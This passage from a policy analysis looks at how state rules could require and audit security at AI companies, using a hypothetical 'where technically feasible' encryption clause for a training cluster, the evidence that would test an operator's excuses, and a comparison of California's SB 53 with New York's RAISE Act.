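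The bill protects the auditor's independence in some ways. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, whereas a laboratory cannot choose its inspector general. State officials who ask for the report get a redacted version.

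Critics can reasonably object that every auditor with deep access might leak the design of the defences or have a laptop stolen. Regulators could address this by limiting what auditors take away, without limiting what they test. A stronger rule would require technical tests of named safeguards, let the regulator approve the auditor, and give a few cleared officials the full results. The public could get a rating for each safeguard, as it did for six unnamed Energy Department sites, but with the company named.

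### A rule with "where technically feasible" in it

Suppose a state adopted a rule resembling the encryption clause in Order 205.1D: "Operators shall encrypt all internal traffic where technically feasible." An AI company with 20,000 graphics processors in 2,500 servers is about to start a 30-day training run. It encrypts its administrators' connections and its internal web services but leaves the traffic between servers unencrypted. The company could defend this choice in several ways.

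| The operator's claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| "Our network cards cannot encrypt." | An equipment list, the makers' specifications, and what was on sale when the company placed the order |
| "Encryption would slow training too much." | The same job timed with encryption on and off, at several cluster sizes and with good settings |
| "Direct transfers between processors are not traffic." | Nothing technical; the rule has to define the word |
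| "We have one tenant, so nobody inside could spy on anyone else." | A list of everyone with physical or administrator access, including the landlord's staff |
| "We already encrypt everything we can." | Data captured at places the inspector chooses |

The second claim is the one most likely to mislead. Suppose communication takes up a fifth of the running time and encryption makes it 40 percent slower. If the processors sit idle while they communicate, the whole job takes longer by

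extra time = share spent communicating × slowdown of communication = 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent.

The operator could truthfully report a 40 percent slowdown, although the run would take 32.4 days instead of 30. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the extra time would cost about $2.3 million. The loss would be smaller if the processors could calculate while data is in transit. An inspector should therefore ask how long the whole job takes, and should also check the settings, which made a large difference in the Blackwell tests described earlier.

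Encryption that causes a costly slowdown is still technically feasible in the ordinary sense. The operator's argument is that encryption is too expensive, and the rule as written does not clearly allow or forbid that argument.

An inspector can easily do a partial check of the last claim by sending a file with a known phrase from one server to another and looking for the phrase in data copied from the network between them. If the phrase appears, the traffic is not encrypted. If it does not, compression might have hidden it, so the inspector also needs to see how the network cards are set up.

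The fourth claim has some merit as an argument about risk, but it has nothing to do with feasibility. It belongs in a waiver request, where someone would have to accept it. The operator could correctly add that encryption would not stop an intruder with administrator rights on a server, which is a good reason for the state to require other safeguards as well.

A better version of the rule might read like this:

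1. Operators encrypt all data that passes between servers, or between servers and storage, including direct memory transfers.
2. An operator may leave a link unencrypted if tests on its own equipment show that encryption would lengthen its main workload by more than a fixed percentage.
3. The operator gives the regulator the test results, the settings and a substitute safeguard for that link.
4. The exception ends after two years or when the operator replaces the network equipment, whichever comes first.

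The acceptable percentage slowdown is a policy choice. A state might accept a large slowdown for a model whose theft would endanger many people, but only a small one for a recipe chatbot.

### Detailed rules, old rules and paperwork

Many people in the field object that detailed security rules go out of date and lead companies to focus on paperwork, and the laboratory record gives plenty of support for this. Some Energy Department sites were still using a NIST rulebook years after NIST withdrew it. Measurements also go out of date quickly. An exemption based on the 2025 tests of encrypted training would have looked far too generous a year later, when tests on newer equipment and different software found a much smaller slowdown.

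General rules have a paperwork problem too. Because New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the safest framework is one that promises little. A company that promises "appropriate" protection, rather than encryption of all internal traffic, gives the state nothing to enforce, although New York's demand for detail may make such language harder to defend. The fines are also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

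Published proposals differ on how to solve this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, drawn partly from the industry's best practices, and hold companies to them. The advocacy group complains that SB 53 is hard to update. The law's yearly review supports this complaint, since it covers advice on who should count as a frontier developer but not on what security such a developer should have.

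The group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because that version required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with a framework duty much closer to California's, so the model the group recommended is no longer in New York law. Ian Lee's proposals for the Genesis Mission, described earlier, put more weight on monitoring and on tests that go beyond checklists. Lee was writing about federal laboratories, but an AI company's training cluster needs both as well.

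The two approaches can work together. A legislature could write the lasting requirements into law: protecting the weights, justifying every exception with evidence, and letting outsiders test the result. An agency could then set the technical limits in a standard that it must review every year or two. New York's financial regulator may already have enough power to try this. The regulator would need people who can tell a badly configured test from a real limit, and the Energy Department's difficulty in funding its own security rules suggests that such people will be expensive. New York does have a source of money, because the RAISE Act charges large developers for the cost of administering the act.
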